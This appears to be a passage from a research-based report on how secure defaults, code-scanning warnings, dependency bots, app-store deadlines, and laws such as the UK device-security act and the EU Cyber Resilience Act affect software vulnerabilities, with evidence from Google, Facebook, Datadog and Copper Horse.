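Kern reports that hundreds of complex web applications built on Google's protected frameworks have together averaged fewer than one report of cross-site scripting a year. In the hundreds of applications that use the database library, nobody has reported an SQL injection flaw for more than a decade. Google has paid outsiders millions of dollars for finding cross-site scripting in its products, so people were probably looking for it.

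Wang and colleagues provide before-and-after figures for one heavily developed product, counting only cross-site scripting flaws that arise in code running in the browser. Google received reports of ten such flaws in the year before the team adopted the new rules, two during the year of adoption and one in the year after. Chance would rarely produce so large a drop. But if an unusually bad year persuaded the team to adopt the rules, the next year would probably have been better anyway.

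The company-wide evidence is more convincing. Google made the compiler checks compulsory for all its JavaScript in early 2018 but exempted existing files that broke the rules. Over roughly the next two years, this kind of cross-site scripting made up a shrinking share of the high-priority vulnerabilities that outsiders reported. A growing share of the remaining flaws came from the exempted code, even though the amount of that code was falling.

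That is similar to having a comparison group, because the same outsiders were searching both kinds of code at the same time. The difference in age would have favored the old code, because new code normally contains more flaws. So the checks very probably caused much of the improvement, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other security measures may have contributed to the company-wide figures.

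The checks are partly a mandate, because developers at Google can't override them without an expert's permission. Before 2018, Google had developed its safe types but applied the compiler checks only to selected projects that opted in. Most teams got the safe types and the compulsory checks at the same time, so the study can't show how much the types would have reduced vulnerabilities if they had been optional.

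In October 2018, a company-wide awareness campaign at Google helped with the old code, as engineers replaced forbidden operations in their existing projects. Questions to the security experts rose during those weeks and then settled at about one a week, while developers submitted around 10,000 changes involving JavaScript. The campaign had unusual advantages because the compiler could identify every line that needed changing and a safe replacement was usually available.

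### Changing a setting in a finished product

A product's customers also make security decisions, often without realising it. Customers who rent online storage can keep each container of files private or open it to anyone on the internet, and many data leaks began with a container that someone had opened by mistake. Amazon has blocked public access by default for new containers in its S3 service since April 2023, and Microsoft has done the same for new Azure storage accounts since November 2023.

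Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that the share of its customers' Azure containers open to the public fell from 5% to 2.6% in about a year. In 2025 it was 1.3%, according to Datadog Security Labs (2025). For Amazon's service, the share fell only from 1.5% to 1.48% between 2023 and 2024.

The Amazon figures are a poor test of the default. Datadog published its 2023 results in November, seven months after Amazon's change, so they probably don't reflect conditions before it. Tafani-Dereeper (2025) also points out in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* that the new default doesn't cover older containers. And some owners want their files to be public.

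Microsoft's default likewise applies only to new accounts. If all the existing containers had stayed as they were, the total number would have needed to nearly double within a year for the public share to fall from 5% to 2.6%. That could happen in a growing business, but owners may also have deleted old containers or made them private, and Datadog's sample of customers may have changed. The default probably contributed to the fall, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

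Datadog also checked whether servers rented from Amazon enforced a safer access method that makes their credentials harder to steal. Of the servers started in the previous two weeks, 42% enforced it, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Amazon had recently introduced several ways to turn on enforcement by default, but awareness of the problem had also grown. Across all servers, only 32% enforced the safer method, although 70% had used nothing else for two weeks, so many owners could have switched off the old method without breaking anything.

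Insecure defaults persist for the same reason. Azure's AI services create access keys that don't expire quickly, and 97% of the organisations using them leave this unchanged, according to Datadog. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined servers that connect AI models to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. It estimates that 6.8% required no login, and attributes this mainly to current templates and frameworks that make insecure settings the easiest option.

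The database MongoDB seems at first to be a counterexample. *Number of leaking MongoDB databases increasing* (Dissent, 2015) reports a warning from John Matherly, the founder of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Matherly warned that the number of MongoDB databases anyone could open had risen, even though newer versions accepted connections only from the same computer by default. Many of the open databases ran version 3.0, and he concluded that people were changing the setting.

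That was probably only part of the explanation. According to MongoDB's documentation, only the official Linux packages had the new default in versions 2.6 to 3.4, and all copies had it only from version 3.6, so some people running version 3.0 may never have received it. Many others hadn't updated at all. Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid* found that 40% of the exposed databases ran a very old version, 1.8.1.

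People who changed the setting to allow outside connections often had a good reason, because a company may well run its website and database on different computers. But as *NoSQL Breakdown* explains, most databases of this type let anyone in without a password by default, so that one change could expose all the data. A better default would have required a password as soon as the database accepted outside connections.

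### Costs, escape hatches and imitators

Google's approach needs few security staff for a company of its size. In a submission to the US standards agency NIST, Google estimated that preventing cross-site scripting requires about a dozen full-time security engineers on an ongoing basis. They oversee the work of more than 10,000 developers. During the first months of large-scale adoption, experts received fewer than eight exemption requests a week on average. Wang and colleagues report that by the end of 2020, fewer than 1% of Google's JavaScript files were exempt from any of the checks.

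Other companies can't copy Google's approach so easily. Wang and colleagues list four conditions that keep the effort low: compulsory code review, a shared codebase that a central team can inspect, rules about who must approve changes to particular files, and a single build system. In a company where each team has its own tools, nobody can forbid an operation everywhere at once. A small company also can't spread the effort of designing safe modules over hundreds of applications. Google has released much of its checker and library for free, but cross-site scripting still topped MITRE's ranking of software weaknesses in 2025, which suggests that most websites have no comparable protection.

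Smaller companies can get safe defaults more cheaply by choosing a language, framework or online service that already has them. *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021), a study of how websites set up their encrypted connections, found that using a cloud provider was one of the strongest predictors of a correct set-up, and that most individually managed servers were not set up correctly. Companies that use cloud providers may differ in other ways, but the study also found that when many sites shared a configuration, a provider had almost always set it up.

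Every default of this kind needs an escape hatch, which people can misuse. Kern describes how a determined developer could get a visitor's text into a `TrustedSqlString` by assembling it from single letters that appear in the source code. He says this isn't a significant problem at Google, where such code would look obviously wrong. The method protects well-meaning people from mistakes, but a company without careful reviewers might see many more such workarounds.

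Developers who write `unsafe` Rust code need to know how to use it safely. Vander Stoep says Google is adding a detailed lesson on it to its Rust course, partly because of the flaw in CrabbyAVIF. Training the people who write and review the 4% of code that is `unsafe` is much easier than making every developer an expert on memory safety. In C and C++, however, risky operations can occur almost anywhere. A company that can't ban these operations can use a tool that warns about suspicious lines, but developers then have to decide what to do about each warning.

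## When do developers act on warnings from security tools?

Most tools that warn about suspicious lines of code use static analysis, which means they examine the code without running it. The simplest search for risky patterns, such as any use of `strcpy`. More advanced tools follow data through the program, for instance from a visitor's request to a database command.

Facebook built Zoncolan to find security flaws in the more than 100 million lines of code behind its website. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, an article by the company's tool developers, describes a flaw that Zoncolan prevents. A form for adding someone to a group took the member's number from the visitor's request and put it into a web address. An attacker who replaced the number with `../../users/delete_user/` could make the form delete the user's account instead. Zoncolan finds such flaws by tracing the value from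 the request to the address.

No tool can judge every program correctly, so designers have to trade missed flaws against false alarms. False alarms can outnumber correct warnings because most code is safe. Suppose a program has 10,000 database queries, 20 of which are vulnerable to injection. A scanner that catches 90% of the vulnerable queries and wrongly flags only 2% of the safe ones would produce 18 correct warnings and about 200 false ones. Developers would still have to work out which warnings are real, then repair and test the code.

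### The same tool, overnight and during code review

Infer, another Facebook tool, looks mainly for errors that cause crashes and similar faults. At first it ran every night on the entire codebase of Facebook's Android app. Its developers assigned 20 to 30 of the issues it found to the engineers who seemed best able to fix them, but the engineers fixed almost none. The team then had Infer check each change when an engineer submitted it for code review and post its findings as comments. Engineers fixed more than 70% of these, although the false-alarm rate, which the team put below 20%, had not changed.

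Facebook's engineers were not surprised that developers acted more often on warnings during code review than on warnings about old code. A warning about old code forces developers to drop their current work and remember how it works, whereas during a review they are already thinking about the lines in question. It is also hard to tell who should fix an old flaw, and the person who wrote it may have left.

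The two deployments differed in scope as well as timing. The overnight run covered the whole codebase, while the review comments normally mentioned only problems that the change had introduced. Developers have less reason to touch old code that seems to work. In a survey described in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, developers considered 74% of the issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in existing code. Facebook's improvement is far too large to be due to chance, but some of it probably came from showing engineers more relevant flaws.

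Lists of warnings can work for people whose job is to review them. Zoncolan's full list goes to Facebook's security engineers, who identify the real problems and assign the product team a task with instructions. Over six months, the list led to action on 122 severe flaws, while checks during code review stopped 211. Ordinary engineers would struggle to sort warnings this way. According to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), one engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, and an important warning may be missed among trivial ones.

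### Google's rules for showing a warning

Google had also tried an overnight list. In 2006 it began running a checker called FindBugs on its code every night and displaying the results on a dashboard, which few developers visited. In May 2009 it held what was in effect an awareness campaign, a company-wide week in which hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 FindBugs warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 640 (16%). Many of the flaws were real but not important enough to fix.

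Google then moved the warnings into code review, and this failed too. Developers lost confidence in the tool because of its false alarms, and colleagues saw different results because each of them could filter the warnings. Google dropped the system in 2011. Showing a warning at the right moment evidently isn't enough if developers don't trust it.

Its successor, Tricorder, and Google's compilers follow stricter rules.

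| Where the warning appears | False alarms allowed | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| In the compiler, as an error that stops the build | None | Concerns correctness, not style; easy to fix, if possible with an automatic repair |
| In code review, as a comment | Under 10% | Clear to any engineer; includes guidance on the repair; matters for code quality |

Google doesn't show ordinary compiler warnings, because its developers ignored them. Before it turns a check into an error, it fixes every existing instance of the problem in its codebase.

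Google counts any warning that leads to no useful action as a false alarm, even if it is technically correct. One check correctly flagged misuse of a text-formatting function, but about once a week a developer complained that it was wrong. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message. Developers can mark any warning as "Not useful", and Google switches off checks that get too many of these clicks until their authors improve them.

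In early 2018, Google's Tricorder examined about 50,000 code changes a day. Each day, reviewers asked for a fix more than 5,000 times, authors applied ready-made repairs about 3,000 times, and people clicked "Not useful" 250 times. Google later reported in a book chapter that just under 5% of warnings overall were false alarms. Developers evidently use Tricorder willingly, since managers don't usually require it. But the figures include style problems and ordinary bugs, so we can't tell how many vulnerabilities Tricorder prevents.

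The rules also keep Google's developers from learning about serious flaws found by a check that is wrong half the time. Facebook sends Zoncolan's less certain findings to a security engineer on duty, who can block the change.

### A warning built into a library

*Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised experiment that tested a warning on 53 developers, nearly all professionals. The participants wrote Python code to encrypt a text and to create and store an encryption key. Some used the ordinary version of PyCrypto, a popular encryption library. The others used a modified version that printed the warning when they ran a program that used certain insecure methods. The warning identified the risky line, explained the danger and offered replacement code.

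Gorski and colleagues report that 73% of participants who received the warning fixed their insecure code. That is 8 of 11 solutions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 94%. The result is more convincing because only one of the 22 solutions in the comparison group that would have triggered the same warnings became secure.

More people gave up in the group with the modified library (90 of 115) than in the other group (34 of 62), which could have distorted the comparison. But only five of the 90 had seen a warning. Even if we count all five as failures, 8 of 16 warned developers ended up with secure code. The effect is very probably real, but its size is uncertain.

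In the password experiments, a client's request drew attention to security but didn't mention that MD5 was weak. A warning like this one can do both, but it appeared for only half of the 22 insecure solutions in its group, because the researchers hadn't covered every possible mistake. A library also has no information about the developer's purpose. This library's warning recommended SHA-512 to anyone using MD5. SHA-512 works well for checking whether a file has changed, but it is too fast for storing passwords, which need a function such as bcrypt.

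### What most scanners offer

Developers seem to act on warnings that arrive while they are working on the code, are nearly always right and come with a fix. Few scanners produce such warnings. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 static security analysers from the research literature. Most look for a small set of well-known flaws, and the vulnerabilities they detect are rarely exploitable. Researchers usually tested the tools on small collections of code they had assembled themselves, so it's hard to know how the tools would perform on other code. Unexploitable flaws may still be worth fixing, but warnings about them give busy developers a reason to ignore later warnings.

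Wadhams (2024) reviewed 89 papers in *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* and found that false alarms were the most common complaint. Wadhams also cites Nachtigall and colleagues, who tested 46 tools and found that over half gave too little detail in their warnings and over three-quarters made poor suggestions for fixes.

Better tools would remove only some of the obstacles. Kholoosi, Le and Babar (2026), in *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management*, reviewed 57 studies of people who deal with vulnerabilities at work. The persistent problems included tools that didn't fit into daily work, lack of time and expertise, and uncertainty about who was responsible.

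### Updates that are ready to accept

When a flaw is in a dependency, meaning outside code that a program uses, a fix often exists already. The dependency's maintainers publish a fixed version, and the program's developers have to switch to it. Dependabot, a GitHub bot, prepares this change and opens a request that the developers can accept or reject.

*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) examined about 540,000 of Dependabot's update requests in 1,823 projects. Developers accepted 70% of the routine updates and about 75% of those that fixed a known vulnerability. They accepted half of the successful routine updates within about four hours. Projects that used Greenkeeper, an earlier bot, updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without it, but accepted only 32% of its requests. Developers worried that updates would break their programs,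 and they grew tired of the notifications. The comparison favors Dependabot because the 2022 study included only projects that had accepted at least ten of its requests.

Fatigue remains a problem. The median project had received 204 requests from Dependabot, and 31% of the 131 developers who answered a survey agreed that it often opened more than they could handle. About 11% of the projects had switched to an alternative. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) describes a setting that delays updates and groups them. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also delays any security fixes among the routine updates.

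Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, examined 1,677 cases in which a project using a vulnerable Java library eventually adopted the fixed version.

| Dependabot at the time | Cases | Median delay after the fix came out | Took more than 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of use | 993 | 110.6 days | 53% |
| Security updates only | 542 | 73.2 days | 47% |
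| Routine updates switched on | 142 | 10.4 days | 31% |

Security updates probably helped less than routine updates because they start later. Dependabot can request a security update only once the vulnerability is public, and the fixed version usually comes out before that. Routine updates bring in the fix whether or not anyone has heard of the vulnerability. Hasan and colleagues read a sample of 171 requests and discussions linked to the updates, and only 12 mentioned the vulnerability. Most of these developers apparently fixed it without responding to a security warning, as they would have with a safe default.

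The projects chose their own settings, however, and those with routine updates may also have had better tests and more active developers. In the 613 JavaScript projects that He and colleagues studied, for example, dependencies were on average 49 days out of date when the project adopted Dependabot and 25 days out of date three months later. But the average had fallen by just as much in the three months before adoption, so some projects were already updating their dependencies. The researchers' statistical model still showed a sharp drop at adoption, which suggests that the bot also helped.

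### Stopping a password before it leaks

Developers sometimes leave passwords or access keys in code that they share. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) cites a survey by Krause and colleagues in which 30.3% of developers had encountered such a leak. A late warning is much less useful for these leaks than for other flaws, because code-hosting systems keep every earlier version of a file, and deleting a password from the latest version leaves it in the history. If the code is public, the developer has to replace the password because someone may already have copied it.

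GitHub scans code for credentials such as access keys before accepting it, and has done so by default for public projects since early 2024. If it finds one, it blocks the upload. The developer can override the block by choosing a reason, such as that the warning is wrong or that they will fix the problem later.

Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues (2022), in *Why secret detection tools are not enough*, studied why developers at a software company bypassed warnings about secrets in their code. The developers classified half of the warnings as false alarms. They also bypassed warnings for reasons that more accurate scanning would not change: they were short of time, weren't going to ship the code or thought the risk was low.

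Leaks don't seem to have fallen overall. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning, found 23.8 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2024, 25% more than in 2023. Developers may also have published more code, so the increase doesn't show that the block failed. GitHub mainly blocks keys with a recognisable format, while more than half of the secrets GitGuardian found were of other kinds, such as ordinary passwords. A better test would compare leaks of the key types GitHub blocks with leaks of the types it doesn't, before and after the change. Developers can also now leak secrets in places that existing scanners don't cover, such as the written instructions they give to AI agents.

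### Warnings with a deadline

Developers may face no consequences for ignoring a code review comment, but an app store can penalize them for ignoring a warning. Google Play, the main store for Android apps, scans apps for certain known flaws and sends the developer an explanation and a deadline. After the deadline, depending on the flaw, Google may refuse any update that still contains it or remove the app from the store. The warning therefore comes with a mandate like Microsoft's release gate, except that Google imposes its mandate on other companies.

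Google reported in 2019 that the programme had helped more than 300,000 developers fix over a million apps in about five years, including 75,000 apps in 2018. These totals don't give a fix rate, because they leave out the warned apps that stayed vulnerable. They also don't show how much the deadline mattered compared with the explanation, since some developers would have responded to a simple email. Google could measure the deadline's effect by giving randomly chosen developers a longer one and comparing the two groups' fix rates when the shorter deadline expired.

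The type of penalty also matters. Blocking updates pressures developers who still work on their app, but it leaves abandoned apps in the store with their flaws. Only removing those apps protects people who might still download them.

A false alarm also does much more harm when it can take a product off the market. Deadlines therefore work much better for flaws that a scanner can identify reliably, such as an outdated library with a known vulnerability, than for missing permission checks.

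## Do voluntary pledges and laws change what vendors ship?

Google can impose deadlines on app developers because it runs the store. Makers of cameras and door locks sell through many shops, so usually only a government can set the same requirement for all of them. The United Kingdom asked these manufacturers to improve security, then required them to six years later. The same researchers counted how manufacturers responded throughout.

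### A British code that became law

In 2018 the UK government published a code of practice with 13 voluntary guidelines for internet-connected consumer devices, such as speakers, thermostats and baby monitors. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the government first preferred to let the industry regulate itself but became concerned about the code's uptake. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that many manufacturers told the government they would rather face regulation than compete on security. This preference makes sense because customers can't see how secure a camera is, so a company that spends money on security may lose sales to a cheaper rival, while a law imposes the cost on both.

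Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and three requirements based on the code took effect on 29 April 2024. Manufacturers may no longer give their devices a shared or easily guessed default password. They must publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and say when people who report one will get an acknowledgement and progress updates. They must also publish the minimum period for which a product will receive security updates. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the UK's technology department, gives the maximum fine as £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

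The second requirement is the easiest to track because anyone can check a manufacturer's website for a vulnerability disclosure policy, which is a published way for outsiders to report security flaws. Copper Horse, a British security consultancy, has checked manufacturers of popular devices around the world every year since 2018. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Neve and Rogers, 2024) covers the results up to 2024, and *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) has the latest.

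| Year | Manufacturers with a policy | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.70% | Government publishes the voluntary code |
| 2019 | 13.30% | |
| 2020 | 18.90% | |
| 2021 | 21.60% | Government introduces the bill in November |
| 2022 | 27.11% | Parliament passes the Act in December |
| 2023 | 23.99% | Researchers expand the sample from 332 to 446 manufacturers |
| 2024 | 35.59% | Law takes effect in April |
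| 2025 | 40.53% | |

The share of manufacturers with a policy nearly tripled between 2018 and 2022, while the code was still voluntary, but almost three quarters still had none at the end of that period. The code may have helped, but there was no comparison group, and by late 2021 manufacturers could expect a law.

In 2023, the number of manufacturers with a policy rose from 90 to 107, but the share with one fell because the researchers had added many companies that were less likely to have a policy.

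### What the law added

The share rose by 11.6 percentage points in 2024, compared with about 4.4 points a year between 2018 and 2022. At that earlier pace, the expanded sample would have reached about 28%. The actual figure was roughly seven points higher, a difference of about 33 manufacturers. This is a rough estimate from a short series, and the European Union was also finalising its own law that year.

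Neve and Rogers point out that the older, smaller sample had been on course for about 35% in 2024 anyway. The law may still have had an effect, because the companies in that sample had been doing better than those in the expanded sample, which needed an unusually large increase to reach the same level.

The content of the new policies is better evidence of the law's effect. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of manufacturers with any policy rose by 56, and the number whose policy also stated response times, as the British law requires, rose by 55, from 42 to 97. A general growth of interest in security would probably have produced more policies without response times too. The same information had been part of a European standard since 2020, but only 9.42% of manufacturers provided it in 2023, compared with 21.18% in 2024 and 27.70% in 2025. Some companies' policies also mention the British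 law.

After that jump, growth returned to its earlier pace, at 4.94 points in 2025. Panesar and colleagues had expected more, given the laws already in force or on their way. Growth fell short partly because new companies keep entering the market. Of the 68 manufacturers added to the sample in 2025, only 16 (23.53%) had a policy, compared with 43% of the others. The sample also includes companies that don't sell in the UK, so the overall rate of 40.53% doesn't measure compliance with British law.

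The researchers' checks of large retailers come closer to that. They looked up the manufacturers of each shop's most popular connected products and counted how many had a policy.

| Location of the retailers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 23 of 41 (56%) | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| EU | 38 of 67 (57%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| US | 22 of 58 (38%) | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

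In their text, Panesar and colleagues swap the 2025 totals for Europe and the US, so the figures here come from their counts for each shop.

In the year the law took effect, the share rose by 17 points at British retailers, 5 at European ones and 7 at American ones. We would expect this pattern if the law worked, since British retailers are also liable for what they sell. But in 2025 the American share rose by 32 points, far more than the British share, although America had no comparable law. Some of that increase is due to a change in the sample. The researchers counted 29 manufacturers at Walmart in 2024 but only the top 15 in 2025, and popular brands are more likely to have a policy. The British law may also have helped American customers, because a policy published for one country is available everywhere. If so, comparing countries underestimates the law's effect. New EU security rules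 for wireless devices, which applied from 1 August 2025 according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), further complicate the comparison.

In 2025, all 15 manufacturers at three British retailers, Currys, John Lewis and Argos, had a policy, compared with nine of 15 at Amazon UK. The law has apparently had more success with established shops, which choose their suppliers, than with marketplaces where thousands of sellers list their own goods. The consumer organisation Which? found the same problem with update periods. *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech* reports that Which? examined 282 listings for cameras and doorbells on Amazon, eBay and Temu in the law's first two days and judged that 248 (88%) broke the rule.

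Brands did better than listings. *How long will your smart tech last?*, a Which? check of 128 brands soon after the law took effect, found that 59% had published a clear update period, 18% had an unclear one and 23% had none that Which? could find. *Big brands leave consumers in the dark over smart product updates* reported a Which? survey of more than 220 brands a few months earlier, in which 58% had no policy, refused to comment or didn't answer. The 58% and 23% aren't directly comparable, because the samples differ and Which? also searched the brands' websites for the later one.

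Shortly before the law took effect, 30 of the 33 manufacturers in DSIT's survey knew about British security rules for these products, but only nine already published an update period for all of their products, so lack of awareness wasn't the main obstacle. Most of the 394 manufacturers the researchers had identified didn't take part, and those that did were probably better prepared than the rest. Of the participants, 58% said they had a contact point for all products, while the researchers found public evidence of one for only 24 of the 70 companies they checked themselves.

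### Default passwords

Of the three requirements, only the password ban directly changes the device. If every camera of a given model ships with the password "admin", anyone who knows this can log in to any of them whose owner hasn't changed the password. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of devices by trying about 60 common username and password combinations.

The usual alternative to a ban is to tell owners to change the password. In *Am I Just Dumb?*, van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026) gave 28 people in the Netherlands some bestselling devices and government advice to follow. In 33 of 84 attempts, participants found no password setting. In 50, they found only the password for an online account with the manufacturer rather than for the device itself, and in 49 of these they believed they had followed the advice. In the remaining attempt, the participant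 found a printer's PIN, but the manufacturer had already made it unique to that printer.

The researchers couldn't find a shared default password on any of the six devices, so the advice had sent people looking for a problem that their devices apparently didn't have. This is weak evidence that the British ban worked, because the researchers bought the devices in the Netherlands in 2025 and had no earlier test to compare them with. California had also required unique passwords, or a forced change at first use, since 2020. Shared passwords may already have been uncommon among popular brands, in which case the ban matters most for cheap, obscure devices that don't appear on a list of bestsellers.

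A convincing test would be to buy two units of each such device from online marketplaces and check whether the password from one opens the other. If researchers had done this in 2023 and again in 2025, we would know much more about what the ban achieved.

### Enforcement and box-ticking

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which enforces the law, now does some of this testing. According to its *Delivery Report 2025/26*, OPSS assessed over 100 products and checked more than 200 disclosure policies in the year to March 2026. It describes the results as a clearer baseline but doesn't report what share of products passed.

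So far OPSS has relied mostly on advice. In its guidance for businesses, *Regulations*, it promises a "pragmatic and proportionate" approach. Its list of enforcement actions for April to September 2024 has no heading for connected devices, and its lists for April to September 2025 and the following six months include no action under this law. In 2026 OPSS was still "building evidence for future enforcement". The increase in disclosure policies therefore came mainly from companies that complied without waiting for a penalty. That is encouraging, but the companies still without a policy are probably the least likely to respond to advice.

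OPSS acts very differently in other industries. It inspected 28 safety glass manufacturers without warning and found that none could at first produce a valid declaration of how its glass performed. It issued nine prohibition notices banning the supply of some products and warned 25 of the companies. By the time it published the results in March 2026, the companies had carried out 88% of the required actions.

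The government has not finished its own assessment of the connected-device law. In August 2026 it was still asking businesses for their views for an interim review, according to notices from the IoT Security Foundation and TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026).

Some of the new disclosure policies seem to be mere formalities. Panesar and colleagues found several in the legal section of a website or only through a search engine, where a researcher with a flaw to report may not look. The link in manuals from Tefal, a kitchen appliance maker, led to a page that no longer existed. Companies with policies also don't always respond promptly to reports. Peloton, an exercise bike maker, responded to only 11% of reports within the times recommended by HackerOne, the platform that handles the reports. Weber, a barbecue company that seems to have adopted its policy because of the British law, did so for 33%.

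Even so, a poor policy may be better than none, since a researcher with no contact at the company can't report a flaw to it. To find out whether the policies protect customers, someone would have to report similar flaws to companies with old policies, new policies and no policy, and record how many each group fixes.

### The Secure by Design pledge

Nine days after the British law took effect, the US agency CISA launched its Secure by Design pledge, a voluntary public promise that is not legally binding. The pledge is mainly for producers of business software, and each signer promised to work towards seven goals within a year.

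| Goal | What signers promised | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password | Take steps that measurably increase its use | Only if the company publishes its figures |
| Default passwords | Make measurable progress in reducing them | Yes, by testing products |
| Vulnerability classes | Take steps towards a significant reduction in at least one | Partly, from public reports |
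| Security updates | Take steps that measurably increase installation by customers | Mostly from the company's figures |
| Disclosure policy | Publish one that permits testing in good faith | Yes, on the website |
| Vulnerability records | State the cause and the affected product accurately | Yes, in the public CVE database |
| Evidence of break-ins | Make it easier for customers to collect | Partly, from the product's features |

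The pledge began with 68 signers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and had more than 250 by early 2025. That is an impressive result for a campaign, but it only measures how many companies made a promise. A company that already met most of the goals could sign with little extra work, so the signers may have been ahead of other companies from the start.

Amazon's progress report shows why it is hard to attribute changes to the pledge. Its cloud division reported that more than 750,000 root users, the most powerful kind of account, turned on multi-factor authentication between April and October 2024. This is the kind of measurable change in customer behavior that the pledge asked for. But Amazon had announced in October 2023, seven months before the pledge existed, that it would require multi-factor authentication for some of those accounts from mid-2024, so customers were responding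 at least partly to that requirement.

A flaw in a signer's product is just as hard to interpret. In January 2025 Ivanti, one of the original signers, disclosed that attackers were exploiting a buffer overflow in its remote-access software. The flaw could easily have predated the pledge, and Ivanti had promised progress on at least one vulnerability class, not a product free of flaws.

The pledge required no baseline and no independent audit. If a company reports that 80% of its customers now use multi-factor authentication, we can't tell whether the share rose, let alone whether the pledge raised it. Companies also choose which numbers to publish, so those that made little progress can say less. CISA invited companies that fell short to explain why, but could not penalise them.

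Still, outsiders could test at least one of the promises. CVE records are public and dated, so researchers could compare how often signers and similar companies stated the cause of a flaw before and after May 2024. A larger increase among signers would be reasonable evidence that the pledge changed their behaviour, though only in how they describe flaws.

### A signature from every supplier

The US government had meanwhile tried to use its purchasing power. In September 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to use only software whose producers had attested in writing that they followed secure development practices. CISA published the standard form for this in March 2024. A senior person at each company had to sign it, confirming, among other things, that the company protected the systems on which it built its software, kept track of outside code and checked for vulnerabilities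 before release.

On 23 January 2026 the budget office withdrew the rule, arguing that the process was unproven and burdensome and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also objected that a single approach had neglected hardware and kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own risks. Agencies can now choose whether to use the form.

The critics were right that the forms were weak evidence. A signed form contained only the company's own account of how it developed software, and agencies didn't normally inspect the code or build systems to check it. A company could follow every listed practice and still ship a query vulnerable to injection. Collecting thousands of forms also took time that agencies and suppliers could have spent on testing.

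But a signed form can matter even if nobody checks it at the time. A company that knowingly makes a false statement to the government risks prosecution or a lawsuit, so someone senior has a personal reason to ask the engineers whether the form is accurate. Such a question might have helped the developers Türpe and colleagues studied, whose managers never scheduled security work. A shared form also spares suppliers from answering a different questionnaire for each agency, a duplication that may now be more common.

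Nobody tested either theory while the rule was in force. It applied fully for less than two years, and the government didn't measure vulnerabilities in suppliers' products before and after they signed. The budget office was right to call the rule unproven, but the rule's withdrawal doesn't show that it failed. The government could have run a trial by asking a random sample of suppliers to prove what they had signed, then comparing the flaws testers later found in their products with those in other suppliers' products.

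### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader. It covers nearly all hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or network, except products such as cars and medical devices that have their own rules. Manufacturers may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must assess its risks, document its security and handle reports of flaws. Authorities can fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for breaking the main requirements, and can take products off the market.

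According to *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR* (2025), the Act also requires products to have secure default settings, unless a manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Manufacturers must provide free security updates, automatically where applicable. They should generally support a product for at least five years, although the wording seems to allow less in some cases. The British law only requires them to publish the support period, and Which? found brands such as Beko that promised just one year.

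Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin notes. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, give more detail within 72 hours and send a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reporting duty covers products already on the market.

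It is too early to expect fewer vulnerabilities. The number of reports will also be a poor measure of the Act's success, because it depends on how many attacks companies notice. The disclosure-policy series showed no acceleration in 2025, although manufacturers could have started preparing for the Act by then. Panesar and colleagues expect a larger rise as the deadlines approach.

Before publishing, Panesar and colleagues asked several experts what the Act required of disclosure policies, and the experts disagreed. Some confused accepting reports from researchers with sending reports to the authorities. The draft technical standard was hard to find, and it would let a company use an ordinary customer-service address for security reports. In their experience this has been disastrous, because the staff who read such messages may not know what to do with them. They think the draft is better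 suited to testing compliance than to helping anyone handle a flaw.

Small firms object mainly to the fixed costs. If assessing and documenting a product costs €50,000, a company that sells a million units can recover this by adding 5 cents to the price of each, while one that sells a thousand would have to add €50. The Act lets small firms use simpler documentation, and authorities can't fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline. But they still have to do most of the work, and some may withdraw products that were safe.

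Open-source projects had a more basic objection to the first draft in 2022. Volunteers feared that they could become liable for a company's product because it contained code they had given away. The final Act exempts software that its developers supply outside commercial activity. It also sets lighter duties, without fines, for organisations such as foundations that support open-source projects used in commercial products. Companies must check the open-source parts of their products and tell the maintainers about flaws they find. This could bring maintainers useful reports and fixes, but also many compliance questionnaires from companies that pay them nothing. The boundary between commercial and non-commercial work is still unclear, so the European Commission has been drafting guidance on it.

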